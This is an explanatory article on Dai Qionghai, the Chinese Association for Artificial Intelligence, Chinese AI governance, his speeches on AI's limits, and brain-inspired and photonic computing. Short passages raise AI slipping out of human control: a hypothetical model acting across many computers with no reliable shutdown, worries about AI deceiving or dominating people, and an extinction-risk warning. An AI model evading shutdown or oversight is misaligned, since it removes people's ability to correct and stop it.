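# Dai Qionghai and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence on AI Governance

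## Who Dai Qionghai is and what the Chinese Association for AI does

Dai Qionghai (戴琼海) is a Chinese engineer and a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His field is computational imaging, the design of cameras and microscopes that use software to do part of the work of a lens. He also chairs the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), the national learned society for AI research. As chair, he speaks publicly about AI's current limits and its dangers. The association has joined in statements on AI governance, which covers laws, technical standards and the ethical codes of professional bodies.

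Imaging overlaps with AI, which partly explains why an imaging specialist like Dai would be asked about AI policy. Tsinghua's official profile, *戴琼海院士简介*, lists his main fields as computational photography and "artificial intelligence (stereo vision)". Stereo vision is the recovery of depth from two or more views of a scene. The profile also presents his best-known instrument, a camera that records at several scales at once, as a promising tool for brain science, and Dai has argued that AI researchers should learn from the brain. Tsinghua University's account of a 2020 conference called him "a leading expert in the field of artificial intelligence", but the text came from CAAI's membership centre, which had some reason to flatter him.

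Dai's offices probably matter more than his work on imaging. China Daily's *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI* (2025) quotes him, as chairman of CAAI, on how quickly ChatGPT and DeepSeek gained users, a topic unrelated to imaging. *2026第十五届中国智能产业高峰论坛举行* (孙, 2026), a People's Daily Online report on an industry forum, lists the CAAI chairmanship before his two Tsinghua-linked posts as dean of the university's School of Information Science and Technology and director of the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology.

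### Career and offices

Dai was born in Shanghai in December 1964. He studied mathematics at Shaanxi Normal University from 1983 to 1987, then worked as an engineer at a steelworks in Xinjiang, in the far northwest. He earned a master's degree in engineering in 1994 and a doctorate in 1996, both at Northeastern University. He joined Tsinghua's Department of Automation in 1999 and became a professor in 2005. He won state technology prizes in 2008, 2012 and 2016; the 2012 prize was a first-class award for invention. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) elected him in November 2017, and in July 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, appointed him a counsellor.

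He had been elected head of CAAI by that same month. According to Tsinghua's account, he opened the association's conference in Hangzhou as its president on 25 July 2020. (English-language sources use both "president" and "chairman" for the office.) Sichuan University's *Chinese Congress on Artificial Intelligence Convened in Chengdu* (2021) names him as chairman in October 2021. He still held the post on 5 December 2026, when he addressed the association's annual congress, according to the technology news site ITBear's *2026中国人工智能大会成都开幕 聚焦前沿与人才培养* (2026). By then he had led the association for at least six years and four months.

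None of these positions lets Dai make binding rules, which in China come from the legislature, the State Council, and ministries and regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China. As a State Council counsellor, he studies policy questions and sends opinions to the government, which may ignore them, and he has no vote in the cabinet.

Members of the CAE, called academicians, have a similar kind of influence. The CAE was created in 1994 as an institution of the State Council. Its members elect new ones by anonymous vote every two years and serve for life. Academician is the highest academic title in Chinese engineering, but 920 Chinese engineers and scientists held it in January 2020, so the title alone does not put anyone close to decision-making. Ministries ask the academy for advice on plans and policies, and it organises studies in response.

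*我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (刘, 杨 and 高, 2021), a paper on the ethical supervision of AI, came out of this system. The CAE funded it through two advisory projects, and Dai was not an author. 刘 and colleagues recommended ethics committees at several levels, from a national body down to research institutes, and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under simplified entry rules while the risks stay contained. They also warned that overly strict laws could discourage start-ups and small firms. Someone with legal authority would have to act on these proposals for them to take effect. 刘 and colleagues acknowledge this limit for ethical codes, which they class as soft measures not backed by the coercive power of the state.

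### The association and the state

CAAI was founded in 1981. According to the Extenics Society, one of its branches, it is the only national academic association for AI authorised by the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers social organisations. CAAI can also recommend candidates for academician, which gives it a modest say in who joins the academies that advise the government.

CAAI sits under the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST, or 中国科协 in Chinese), the umbrella body for the national scientific societies. CAST is not a ministry, but it is not independent of the ruling Communist Party either. Its charter, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), describes it as a people's organisation under the party's leadership and as a "bridge" between scientists and the party and government. CAST's general rules for its member societies, *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019), require every society to serve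 scientists, innovation, the public's scientific literacy, and the decision-making of party and government. The rules also require the societies to uphold the authority of the party's central leadership.

Under its charter, the China Computer Federation (中国计算机学会, 2024), a sister society of CAAI, is a voluntary, non-profit body of individuals and institutions. It accepts guidance and supervision from CAST and the Ministry of Civil Affairs, and it has a party organisation. The charter allows it to study how computing should develop in China, advise government departments and take part in the scientific review of state projects. CAAI is also under CAST and the ministry, so it probably has much the same freedom to act.

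A CAAI statement on AI therefore has no legal force, but it does not come from an outside pressure group either. A society with these obligations is unlikely to publish a position that contradicts official policy. Its statements are better evidence of what Chinese scientists and officials can agree to say than of what the scientists would say on their own.

CAAI does part of its work through branches such as the Extenics Society, some of which are committees on a single subject. Under trial rules from the China Association for Science and Technology (中国科协), a branch has no legal personality and cannot write its own charter. It must work within limits set by its parent society, which is legally responsible for it. CAAI is therefore responsible for documents from its committees, but Dai may not have written or read them.

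CAAI's December 2026 congress in Chengdu gives a fair picture of what the association does from year to year. More than a thousand academics and company representatives attended, ITBear reported. CAAI gave certificates to senior members, published a list of recommended conferences and journals, and released ten major questions for AI in 2027, meant to guide research planning. It also began a partnership with a centre for small businesses under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Dai spoke about basic research and talent. Safety was a small part of the programme, which included more than thirty specialist forums. 新闻晨报's preview, *2026中国人工智能大会（CCAI2026）举办* (2026), listed the safety of large models among the forum topics, along with the building of university departments, unmanned systems and embodied AI (AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle).

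Since 2011, CAAI has also run the Wu Wenjun AI Science and Technology Award, named after a mathematician who pioneered the field in China. The award's rules (中国人工智能学会, *吴文俊人工智能科学技术奖励条例*, 2023) exclude classified projects and forbid the association from charging any fee. CAAI publishes white papers and has set up ethics bodies, and in April 2026 it joined 15 other societies in an initiative on global AI governance.

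Some of these activities influence researchers through reputation. A list of recommended journals can affect where they publish, and a prize can establish a career. *Chinese Association for AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of national AI policies, lists CAAI under networks and collaborative platforms and marks it "non-binding".

### Three meanings of "controllable"

Chinese texts on AI often call for the technology to be "controllable" (可控, *kekong*). The word can refer to three different things, and conflating them causes much confusion.

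In its plainest meaning, a controllable system is one that people can direct, correct and stop. Xi Jinping, China's president, used the word this way at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. 王 and 杨 (2026) report in *习近平出席2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式并发表主旨讲话* that Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. 刘 and colleagues give the opposite example of an airliner that crashed because a data error in its flight-control computer kept the pilots from taking back control. They also blame accidents with driver-assistance systems on exaggerated claims for the technology together with drivers who gave up control.

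"Controllable" can also mean that people understand the system, which researchers usually call explainability. 刘 and colleagues describe the "black box" problem, in which a model works out its own path from input to output and even its designers cannot clearly explain that path. This matters for control because an operator who cannot tell why a system reached a decision will have trouble knowing when to overrule it.

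The remaining meaning concerns supply. *Zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", is a Chinese policy phrase for technology that the country can build and maintain without foreign suppliers. The Shanghai conference had many examples. 新华网's *2026世界人工智能大会开幕* (2026) shows visitors at the stand of the computer maker Sugon, which was presenting a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI processor cards. 王 and 李 (2026), in *汇全球智力 展硬核突破*, describe a Chinese AI chip, the DF1000, on show under the slogan "14nm≈4nm". The slogan implies that a chip made with an older process can do the work of one made with a much more advanced process, and the exhibitor's staff said that the design frees Chinese chipmakers from depending on the most advanced processes. If so, the design makes China more independent of foreign suppliers, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can stop the software that runs on the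 chip.

"Safe and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*) is easy to confuse with "independent and controllable" because the two phrases differ in Chinese by a single two-character word. A translator who writes only "controllable" loses the difference. "Safe and controllable" is one of eight principles that a national expert committee on AI governance issued in 2019, and Xi also used the phrase when he spoke of human control. The title of one of the CAE projects behind the paper by 刘 and colleagues pairs AI safety with "independent and controllable" development, but the paper itself is almost entirely about ethics and supervision.

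A system can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose an office building in China installs a face-recognition gate that runs a neural network on imported chips, and no Chinese firm can yet make equivalent chips. People control the gate, because a guard can overrule it or switch it off. But nobody can say exactly why the network turned a particular visitor away, and the country depends on foreign suppliers for the hardware.

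An autopilot in an imported aircraft, written as a set of explicit rules, is an example of a system that is only understandable. Engineers can read the code and follow every step, but the pilots may still find in an emergency that they cannot take back the controls.

A large language model trained on an all-Chinese cluster would not depend on foreign suppliers, but its inner workings would be as opaque as those of a model trained anywhere else. If its operators let it act on its own across many computers, with no reliable way to shut it down, it would also be out of human control.

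The properties can still support one another. Engineers who understand a model are more likely to find and fix its faults, and a government whose suppliers are all domestic can order them to build in an off switch. But having a domestic chip industry does not ensure that anyone designs the switch and tests that it works.

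## What Dai says about the limits and risks of current AI

In his public speeches, Dai mostly treats the limits of AI as engineering problems. He says current systems use too much computing power, understand less than people do and cope badly with physical objects. He has said less about the dangers of AI. The accounts of four speeches he gave between 2020 and 2026 come from news outlets and Tsinghua and mostly paraphrase him, so the exact wording is often a reporter's.

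### The speeches

On 25 July 2020, Dai gave an opening speech and a keynote at the Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference in Hangzhou, which CAAI hosted with a district government. The city's mayor and a provincial vice governor attended. Tsinghua University reported a first-day online audience of more than 2.6 million.

In the keynote, Dai said that deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, had made important advances but needed a great deal of computing power. He said it did well at specific tasks but remained far from human cognition. He also argued that intelligence needs an "AI body" that interacts with its surroundings and with people, and does not develop in a static "brain".

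Dai also said that the field had outgrown the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human, and he called for new tests. His view looks right in hindsight. *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), which introduces a Chinese journal's special issue on the safety of large models, cites a version of the test with 1.5 million participants. They could not tell whether they were talking to a person or an AI, yet researchers still disagreed about what passing meant. Dai wanted better ways to evaluate AI in general, and nothing in Tsinghua's account suggests that he meant tests of whether a system is safe to release.

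On 7 July 2023, Dai spoke at a forum on the opportunities and risks of general-purpose AI, part of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *算法创新算力突围孕育AI新范式* (2023), in the newspaper Wenhui Bao, reports that he called computing power the biggest bottleneck in AI's development. He proposed photonic computing as a solution, which carries out some operations with light instead of electric current. He said it could make computing a thousand times faster and a million times more energy-efficient, so that the Go-playing program AlphaGo would need a gram of coal instead of a tonne. He expected AI centred on cognition to get started in about ten years.

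The newspaper's account is mostly about one risk, electricity use. Other speakers at the conference directly discussed the control of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed giving AI systems built-in objectives that would stop them from deceiving or dominating people.

Dai addressed public fears more directly on 6 July 2025, in a keynote in Beijing at the annual meeting of CAST, CAAI's umbrella body. China Daily reported that he dismissed concerns about AI replacing human tasks, saying that current large language models cannot make decisions autonomously and rely heavily on human input. He said that deep learning models are so complex that their inner workings are hard to explain. He also showed a video of a humanoid robot that could turn a somersault and climb mountains but failed to put objects on a table when obstacles were in the way.

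In early September 2026, Dai spoke at CAAI's industry forum in Shenzhen about how industry uses AI. He told an audience from government, business and universities that AI was moving from the digital world into the physical one, and listed large models, agents and embodied AI as successive leaps. People's Daily Online quoted him as saying that a technology's vitality depends not only on its breakthroughs but also on whether it can "solve real problems and create real value". In its report, only an official from the industry ministry mentioned safety governance.

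Two months earlier, Gong Ke, the executive director of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, had discussed the same move to embodied AI in an interview summarised in *环球时报英文版专访龚克教授* (2026). He said that it creates opportunities for industry but also makes safety harder to manage in physical settings. Unlike a chatbot, a faulty robot can physically injure someone. Dai's reported remarks in Shenzhen cover only the opportunities.

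### Can models make decisions?

Of Dai's claims, the one about autonomy has become the least accurate, though how inaccurate depends on which decisions he meant. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again until it finishes the task. By late 2026 these agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

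Jarred Sumner describes a much larger job in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). One engineer, supervising Anthropic's model Claude, moved Bun, a software project of about 535,000 lines, to another programming language in 11 days. An agent on a job like this has to decide how to translate each part and what to do when a test fails, but a person decided that Bun should change languages.

China Daily's paraphrase of Dai could mean that a model needs a human instruction at every step, which is out of date, or that people still set the goals, which is true of most current uses.

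Other Chinese researchers were treating this limit as temporary in 2025. The mathematician Zheng Zhiming wrote in *现代技术科学驱动的精准决策大模型* (2025) that AI models remained essentially at the level of data statistics and struggled with complex, changing environments, which is close to Dai's view. But he also described a new advisory project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, Dai's own academy, whose central aim was decision-making ability. 寇, 唐, 陈 and colleagues wrote in *大模型协同的数智决策新范式* (2025) that models were turning from "language generators" into "decision partners", and gave the example of recommending treatment plans to doctors. Dai included agents among AI's leaps in his Shenzhen speech, although the report of the speech does not mention his earlier claim.

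### Jobs

Even if models do depend on people, they could still replace some, because a system that needs one person's instructions can do work that used to take ten.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the program behind its coding agent in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The project still needed human input throughout, but much less than it once would have. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost a job, since GitHub might never have paid for a rewrite at the old price.

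Call centres are a better place to look for job losses, because chatbots can do much of their staff's work. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

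The timing alone can't show that chatbots caused the decline, and the Philippines is a counterexample. Contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the local industry association, cited in The Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Companies may be moving work to cheaper countries while automating some of it, which would reduce employment in rich countries and raise it in Manila.

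A fall of about 5% is far from mass replacement, so Dai was right to reject the most extreme fears. But as China Daily words it, he dismissed concerns about AI replacing human *tasks*. That goes too far, because AI now does many tasks that people used to do, whether or not their jobs disappear.

### Vision and robots

Dai's remarks about vision and robots hold up better. In 2025 he said that computer vision, which he traced to research on cats, can locate and identify things but struggles with complex problems and falls short of human understanding.

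In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those questions than with text.

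These results support Dai's view that vision is a weak point, with two reservations. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it over-represents whatever models are bad at. Also, Dai thought that machines could identify things but not understand them, whereas many of these errors seem to come from failing to see the picture correctly.

The robot failure in Dai's video is no longer typical of the best systems. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a factory, where parts and layout are fairly predictable. A cluttered kitchen table would be closer to the task that Dai's robot failed.

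The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks for *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model not built for robotics, but a robot that fails about four times in ten is of little use around people. Even the 4% failure rate on the production lines would mean 40 failures in every thousand attempts.

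### If nobody can explain the models

Dai's claim that deep learning is hard to explain is widely accepted, and this difficulty has practical consequences. *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究* (张, 岳, 张 and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem in banking and finance, where models assess risk, price assets and detect fraud. Like Dai, it identifies complexity as a cause, and it adds three others: hidden bias in the data, a mismatch between what developers optimise and what regulators want explained, and updates that make an earlier explanation obsolete. For example, a bank could explain its lending model correctly to customers, but that explanation could become false within months if the model is updated.

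This claim is in tension with Dai's reassurance, in the same speech, that AI will go on depending on people. If a model's inner workings are so hard to explain, confidence in that reassurance can't rest on understanding them. It has to rest on observing what models do, and one model's behaviour is a limited guide to that of a larger model trained differently.

In 2023, Dai said that large models had shown "emergence", in which new abilities appear once a system reaches a certain size. If so, nobody can rule out an ability in the next model just because the current one lacks it.

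Dai was speaking only of current models and made no forecast, so his remarks give little comfort to people who worry about future ones.

A better reply is that dependence comes from how people use a model, whatever goes on inside it. People choose the problem, decide which files and machines the model can reach, and check the result. A company can refuse a model access to the payroll system without understanding the model. He Jifeng, a software expert and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made a related argument in October 2026. According to 羊城派's *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026), he said that the depth, limits and quality of everything AI produces depend on the depth of human understanding. He wanted people to be able to define problems, verify output and make moral judgments.

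This reply works only where people do the checking. The Bun project averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one engineer can read carefully, so a supervisor at that pace has to rely largely on automated tests. People can also give a model more access than they should because it saves time. On this view, companies and governments have to maintain human control, and Dai's observation that models need human input does not explain how.

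Other Chinese scientists have drawn more worried conclusions. Wu Hequan, a fellow member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, shares Dai's view that large models mainly compute the most probable output and lack genuine perception. But he raises the point in an interview about reducing the risks of AI agents, China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). A system with a poor grasp of its surroundings may be more dangerous when it can act, because it can do damage without planning to.

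Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences went much further in a briefing to the UN Security Council. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, quotes him in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as saying that the risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind" will be present in both the short and the long term. MIRI has an interest in finding Chinese scientists who share its concerns, so its choice of quotations is weak evidence of how common Zeng's view is. The quotation does show that a prominent Chinese scientist can voice such fears publicly. The accounts of Dai's four speeches contain no comparable warning.

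### Rules the speeches do not discuss

In the four accounts, Dai does not say who should be allowed to release a powerful model, what tests it should pass first, or who should pay when it causes harm. The accounts are short, and he may have discussed these matters in parts that reporters left out, or elsewhere. Most of the audiences had come to hear about technology or industry, which may also explain why the accounts don't cover these questions.

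During the same years, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the country was continuously improving its laws and ethical principles to keep AI "safe, secure and controllable". *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, lists unclear liability, lost jobs and loss of control among the public's worries as China prepares to draft an AI law. It argues against strict rules for everything at once, because the risks depend on a system's abilities and the setting in which people use it. Dai's emphasis on solving real problems would fit either this approach or a stricter one.

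The newspaper Xinmin Evening News described a set of Chinese measures on AI ethics in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025). Under the measures, universities, companies and other organisations are responsible for the ethics of their own AI work, and those with the means should set up ethics committees. Reviewers look at fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and staff qualifications. Developers must keep logs so that investigators can find the stage at fault and the person responsible when something goes wrong.

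Two of Dai's own themes complicate a scheme like this. If deep learning is as hard to explain as he says, reviewers need to know how much explanation is enough, and whether a model that falls short should be kept out of hospitals and banks. And as AI moves into the physical world, more companies share responsibility for what it does. If a warehouse robot injured a worker after an update to its model, investigators might use a log to trace the accident to the update, but lawmakers or courts would still have to decide how to divide the cost among the model's developer, the robot's manufacturer and the warehouse that installed it.

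## Whether brain-inspired AI would be easier to control

Dai's remark that deep learning is hard to explain raises the question of whether a different kind of AI would be easier to understand and therefore to control. One candidate is brain-inspired AI, whose algorithms or hardware copy features of biological brains. Dai's laboratory builds microscopes that record living brains, partly in the hope of improving AI.

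The argument that this work would make AI easier to control starts with better microscopes, which would show how circuits of neurons compute. Researchers would then turn those findings into new algorithms. People would understand these algorithms better than they understand deep learning, so they could more easily control the systems that use them.

Dai has often made the claims about microscopes and algorithms. He is not known to have said that the resulting AI would be easier to control, so that claim is best treated as an inference from his work.

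### What Dai has said about the brain

*From Brain Science to Artificial Intelligence* (Fan, Fang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Dai wrote with four others, sets out the plan most fully. It proposes using new imaging methods to map the brain's changing connections, and combining experiments with theory and statistics. AI researchers would then build systems that can think and make decisions as well as perceive and learn. The purpose was to close the gap between AI and human intelligence. A machine that thinks and decides more like a person would be more capable, but not necessarily easier to overrule.

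Dai's talks follow the same plan. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's notice of his 2020 lecture *脑科学与人工智能*, he hoped to record millions of neurons at once, as a basis for new methods of neural computing. In a July 2025 speech in Beijing, he said that neuroscience relies heavily on microscopic imaging and that digital representations of brain mechanisms would open a new frontier in AI, according to China Daily.

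Dai has mentioned safety at least once in a talk that also covered the brain. The talk's abstract, in City University of Hong Kong's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), presents brain science as a way to move beyond systems that only do specific tasks. According to notes by a blogger who attended, Quality Alchemist's *CityU Distinguished Seminar Series* (2020), Dai named collaboration, safety and equity as the keys to a harmonious relationship between people and AI. But he did so while discussing interaction, after he had finished with brain science.

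Two online forums that Dai co-hosted in May 2026 came closer to connecting brain-inspired AI with control. According to the May 2026 newsletter of the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology, Zhang Yi, a deputy secretary-general of CAAI, presented a "brain-like continuous thinking machine", whose artificial neurons change continuously over time. Two weeks later, Ren Fuji, a specialist in emotional AI, spoke about building trustworthy, empathetic and controllable systems. The newsletter does not include Dai's opinion of the guests' ideas.

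### Recording thousands of neurons at once

A neuron's body is roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, while a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of its brain, is about a centimetre wide. A conventional microscope can show either single cells in a small patch or a coarse view of the whole surface. Dai's group set out to show single cells across the whole surface. The researchers use mice whose neurons make a fluorescent protein that brightens when the cell is active, so a fast enough microscope can film the neurons' activity.

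Their first large instrument, RUSH, lights the whole area at once. A custom-built lens keeps the image sharp to the edges, and 35 cameras each film part of it. Physics World's *Insect-inspired microscope takes videos of blood cells in motion* (2019) describes RUSH following individual cells through the brains of living mice.

RUSH produces flat images. Its successor, RUSH3D, has an array of tiny lenses that captures the direction of the light as well as its position, and a computer uses this to work out depth. Recording direction normally reduces sharpness, but RUSH3D recovers the detail by rapidly shifting the lenses between exposures. It also compares views from different angles to estimate how the optics and the tissue have distorted the light, then corrects the image in software, which replaces some very expensive optics.

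| | RUSH (2019) | RUSH3D (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Field of view | 10 × 12 mm | 8 × 6 mm, to a depth of 0.4 mm |
| Finest detail | 0.8 or 1.2 micrometres | 2.6 micrometres across, 6 in depth |
| Speed | 30 images a second | 20 volumes a second |

The group put RUSH's resolution at 1.2 micrometres in 2019 and at 0.8 micrometres in a 2026 review, *Intravital mesoscale optical imaging* (Wang, Wu and Dai). Either resolution is fine enough to tell neurons apart.

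Counts of neurons vary much more. Dai said that RUSH3D captures the interactions of "hundreds of thousands of neurons", according to Xinhua's *China's super microscope broadens understanding on how cells interact in mammals* (2024). His university, Tsinghua, gives lower numbers. Its *Clever 3D mesoscale microscopy method sees living tissues in real time* reports that the team tracked more than 3,000 neurons over several days, and its *Breaking the Limits of In Vivo Imaging* reports that over 10,000 were recorded simultaneously. Dai may have been counting every neuron in view, including those whose signals the team could not separate.

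Using RUSH3D, the team saw activity across the cortex before a mouse moved. They also saw that the pattern of neurons responding to the same sight changes from one day to the next, which *Long-term mesoscale imaging of 3D intercellular dynamics across a mammalian organ* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) calls "representational drift". If a brain-inspired AI copied this feature, it could be hard to interpret, because an engineer who had worked out what each unit did might have to start again a few days later.

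Dai co-authored the paper on the most recent of these experiments, *Dynamic neuronal ensembles encode burst-suppression revealed by cortex-wide optical-electrical interfaces* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The team combined RUSH with 32 transparent electrodes in a glass window that replaced part of the skull, and recorded about 18,000 neurons in mice. Under deep anaesthesia, a brain's electrical activity alternates between bursts and near silence. More than 11,000 neurons were active mainly during bursts, but about 7,000 others were active mainly in the quiet periods. Someone with only the electrical recording might have concluded that the cortex was inactive during those periods.

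Xiao and colleagues then built a model to predict the neurons' activity from the electrical signals. It worked best during bursts, less well in the quiet periods and worst when the mice were awake, which is the state AI researchers would want to copy.

These experiments support the claim that better microscopes reveal new things about neural circuits, but they are still a long way from explaining how a brain thinks. Eighteen thousand neurons is about one for every five million in a human brain, and a film of neurons firing doesn't show which ones are connected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recording a whole brain in a living animal remains difficult, because tissue scatters light and limits how deep a microscope can image.

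### From the cat's visual cortex to deep learning

The best evidence that brain research can produce new algorithms is historical. Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing them patterns of light. Some neurons, which they named simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they named complex cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere in a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells.

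In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in the neocognitron, a network for recognising handwritten characters. Layers that detected features alternated with layers that tolerated small shifts in a feature's position. At the end of the 1980s, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with a similar layout by backpropagation, which adjusts every connection to reduce the network's errors. It was an early convolutional network, the type that later made deep learning successful at recognising images.

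A convolutional network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across an image. At each position, it multiplies each number in the filter by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. Suppose a three-by-three filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right. The sum is zero on an evenly grey patch and large where a dark area on the left meets a light area on the right, so the filter detects vertical edges, much as a simple cell does. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects.

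That filter is easy to understand, but it is much harder to say why a network with millions of connections mistakes a husky for a wolf. Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries helped supply the network's layout, but the strength of each connection is set by training, not by an engineer. So although convolutional networks made machines much more capable, they remained hard to explain.

In his 2025 speech Dai linked the weaknesses of computer vision to its origin in the cat's visual system instead of the human one. The choice of animal may not be the main problem, because Hubel and Wiesel later found similar cells in monkeys, whose vision is much closer to ours. Even a network that copied human vision could be just as opaque if it learned its connections from data.

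*神经元新发现或将重塑人工智能* (帅, 褚 and 刘, 2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which mice had to guess a hidden rule from sounds, and the scientists changed the rule once the mice had learned it. Under the microscope, one long branch of a neuron carried the animal's guess about the rule while the cell body received the sound, and the neuron compared the two. Artificial neural networks mostly copy the connections between neurons and treat each neuron as a simple unit. If engineers could build this comparison into an algorithm, it might learn new rules from a few examples. That would again be a gain in ability, and a system that quickly forms its own hypotheses could be harder to predict.

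### Computing with light

Dai's group also designs chips that run neural networks with light. The best known are ACCEL, published in Nature in 2023, and Taichi, published in Science in April 2024. Their efficiency comes more from the physics of light than from imitating the brain.

In ACCEL, light from a scene passes through patterned layers that mix it, so each point on the far side receives light from many points in the image, in proportions that depend on the pattern. Training finds a pattern that makes this mixing do sums for a neural network as the light travels. Light-sensitive diodes then turn the result into electric currents, which do the remaining sums by adding together where wires meet. The design avoids converting the signals into digital numbers. According to Tsinghua University's *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (2024), one such conversion takes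 several orders of magnitude more energy than an optical multiplication and addition.

ACCEL processes an image in 72 nanoseconds. Tsinghua University reports an accuracy of 85.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, 92.6% on a video recognition task, and 82.0% on photographs from the ImageNet collection. The ImageNet test had only three categories, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. In a report from Tsinghua University, Dai described the chip as a prototype for specific computing functions and said that a general-purpose version needed much more research.

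Taichi takes on larger tasks and splits the work among many parallel optical units, instead of passing it through a long series of layers as a conventional network does. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists design large-scale photonic chiplet for artificial general intelligence* (2024) lists tasks including sorting photographs into 100 categories and handwritten characters into 1,623, composing music, and generating paintings in a given style. Xinhua describes the accuracy as high but gives no percentages.

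Dividing one by a chip's operations per second per watt gives the energy of each operation in joules, because a watt is one joule per second. ACCEL's figure of 74.8 peta-operations per second per watt works out to 1 ÷ (74.8 × 10¹⁵), or about 13 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule). Tsinghua University (2024) gives 160 tera-operations per second per watt for Taichi, which is 1 ÷ (160 × 10¹²), or about 6 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousand attojoules). By these figures, ACCEL seems to be nearly 470 times as efficient.

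However, the operation counts for ACCEL and Taichi cover different kinds of work. More than 99% of ACCEL's operations take place in the light. Each operation is a multiplication or addition that a digital computer would need to reproduce what the light does. At 4.6 peta-operations per second and 72 nanoseconds per image, ACCEL performs about 330 million operations per image, nearly all in a single passage of light. A larger pattern would increase the count with little extra energy, even if the chip's answers got no better. Taichi has a different optical design and does much larger tasks, so its figures for operations and power cover different things. A fair comparison would require running the same task on both chips, to the same accuracy, and measuring the total energy.

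The group has also tried to move training onto optical hardware. Engineers usually train an optical neural network in a computer simulation, and any mismatch between the simulation and the real device causes errors. In August 2024 the group published a method that trains the network on the physical device, which reduces the need for an accurate simulation.

All this work addresses energy use, and perhaps chip supply. An anonymous industry analyst quoted in Tsinghua's report on ACCEL said the chip might reduce reliance on the photolithography machines needed to make advanced electronic chips. If so, light-based chips could make China's AI more "independent and controllable" in the policy sense. But like the DF1000 chip shown in Shanghai, they would not make a model easier to inspect or stop. A dangerous model would be just as dangerous if it ran on a thousandth of the electricity, and more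 people could afford to run it.

### Would people understand it better?

In an interview by 冀 (2026), *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户*, the neuroscientist Zhang Xu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, says that brain-inspired AI is transparent and explainable and can avoid the false statements that large models produce. Dai's work does not make this claim. Zhang also notes that a human brain runs on 20 watts, while he puts an artificial system of the same size at 8 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much.

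Zhang does not explain in the interview where the transparency would come from. He also helps to set up brain-inspired AI companies, which gives him a reason to be optimistic. His argument about power is better supported, but its implications for control are mixed. He expects families, hospitals and small firms to run and train their own models on cheap local machines. Owners would have more say over their data and could unplug the machine. But regulators would find it harder to check thousands of private models than a few large data centres, and harder to enforce a recall after a serious fault.

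Modular design is a more promising reason to think brain-inspired AI would be easier to control. *脑科学与类脑人工智能* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists modular networks among five features of the brain that AI could copy. If one part of a household robot handled vision, another planned movements and another checked for people nearby, engineers could test each part separately and stop the robot whenever the safety check failed. This works only if each part keeps the same function. The list also includes wiring that changes with activity, and a robot that rewired itself in use could drift from the design its engineers had tested.

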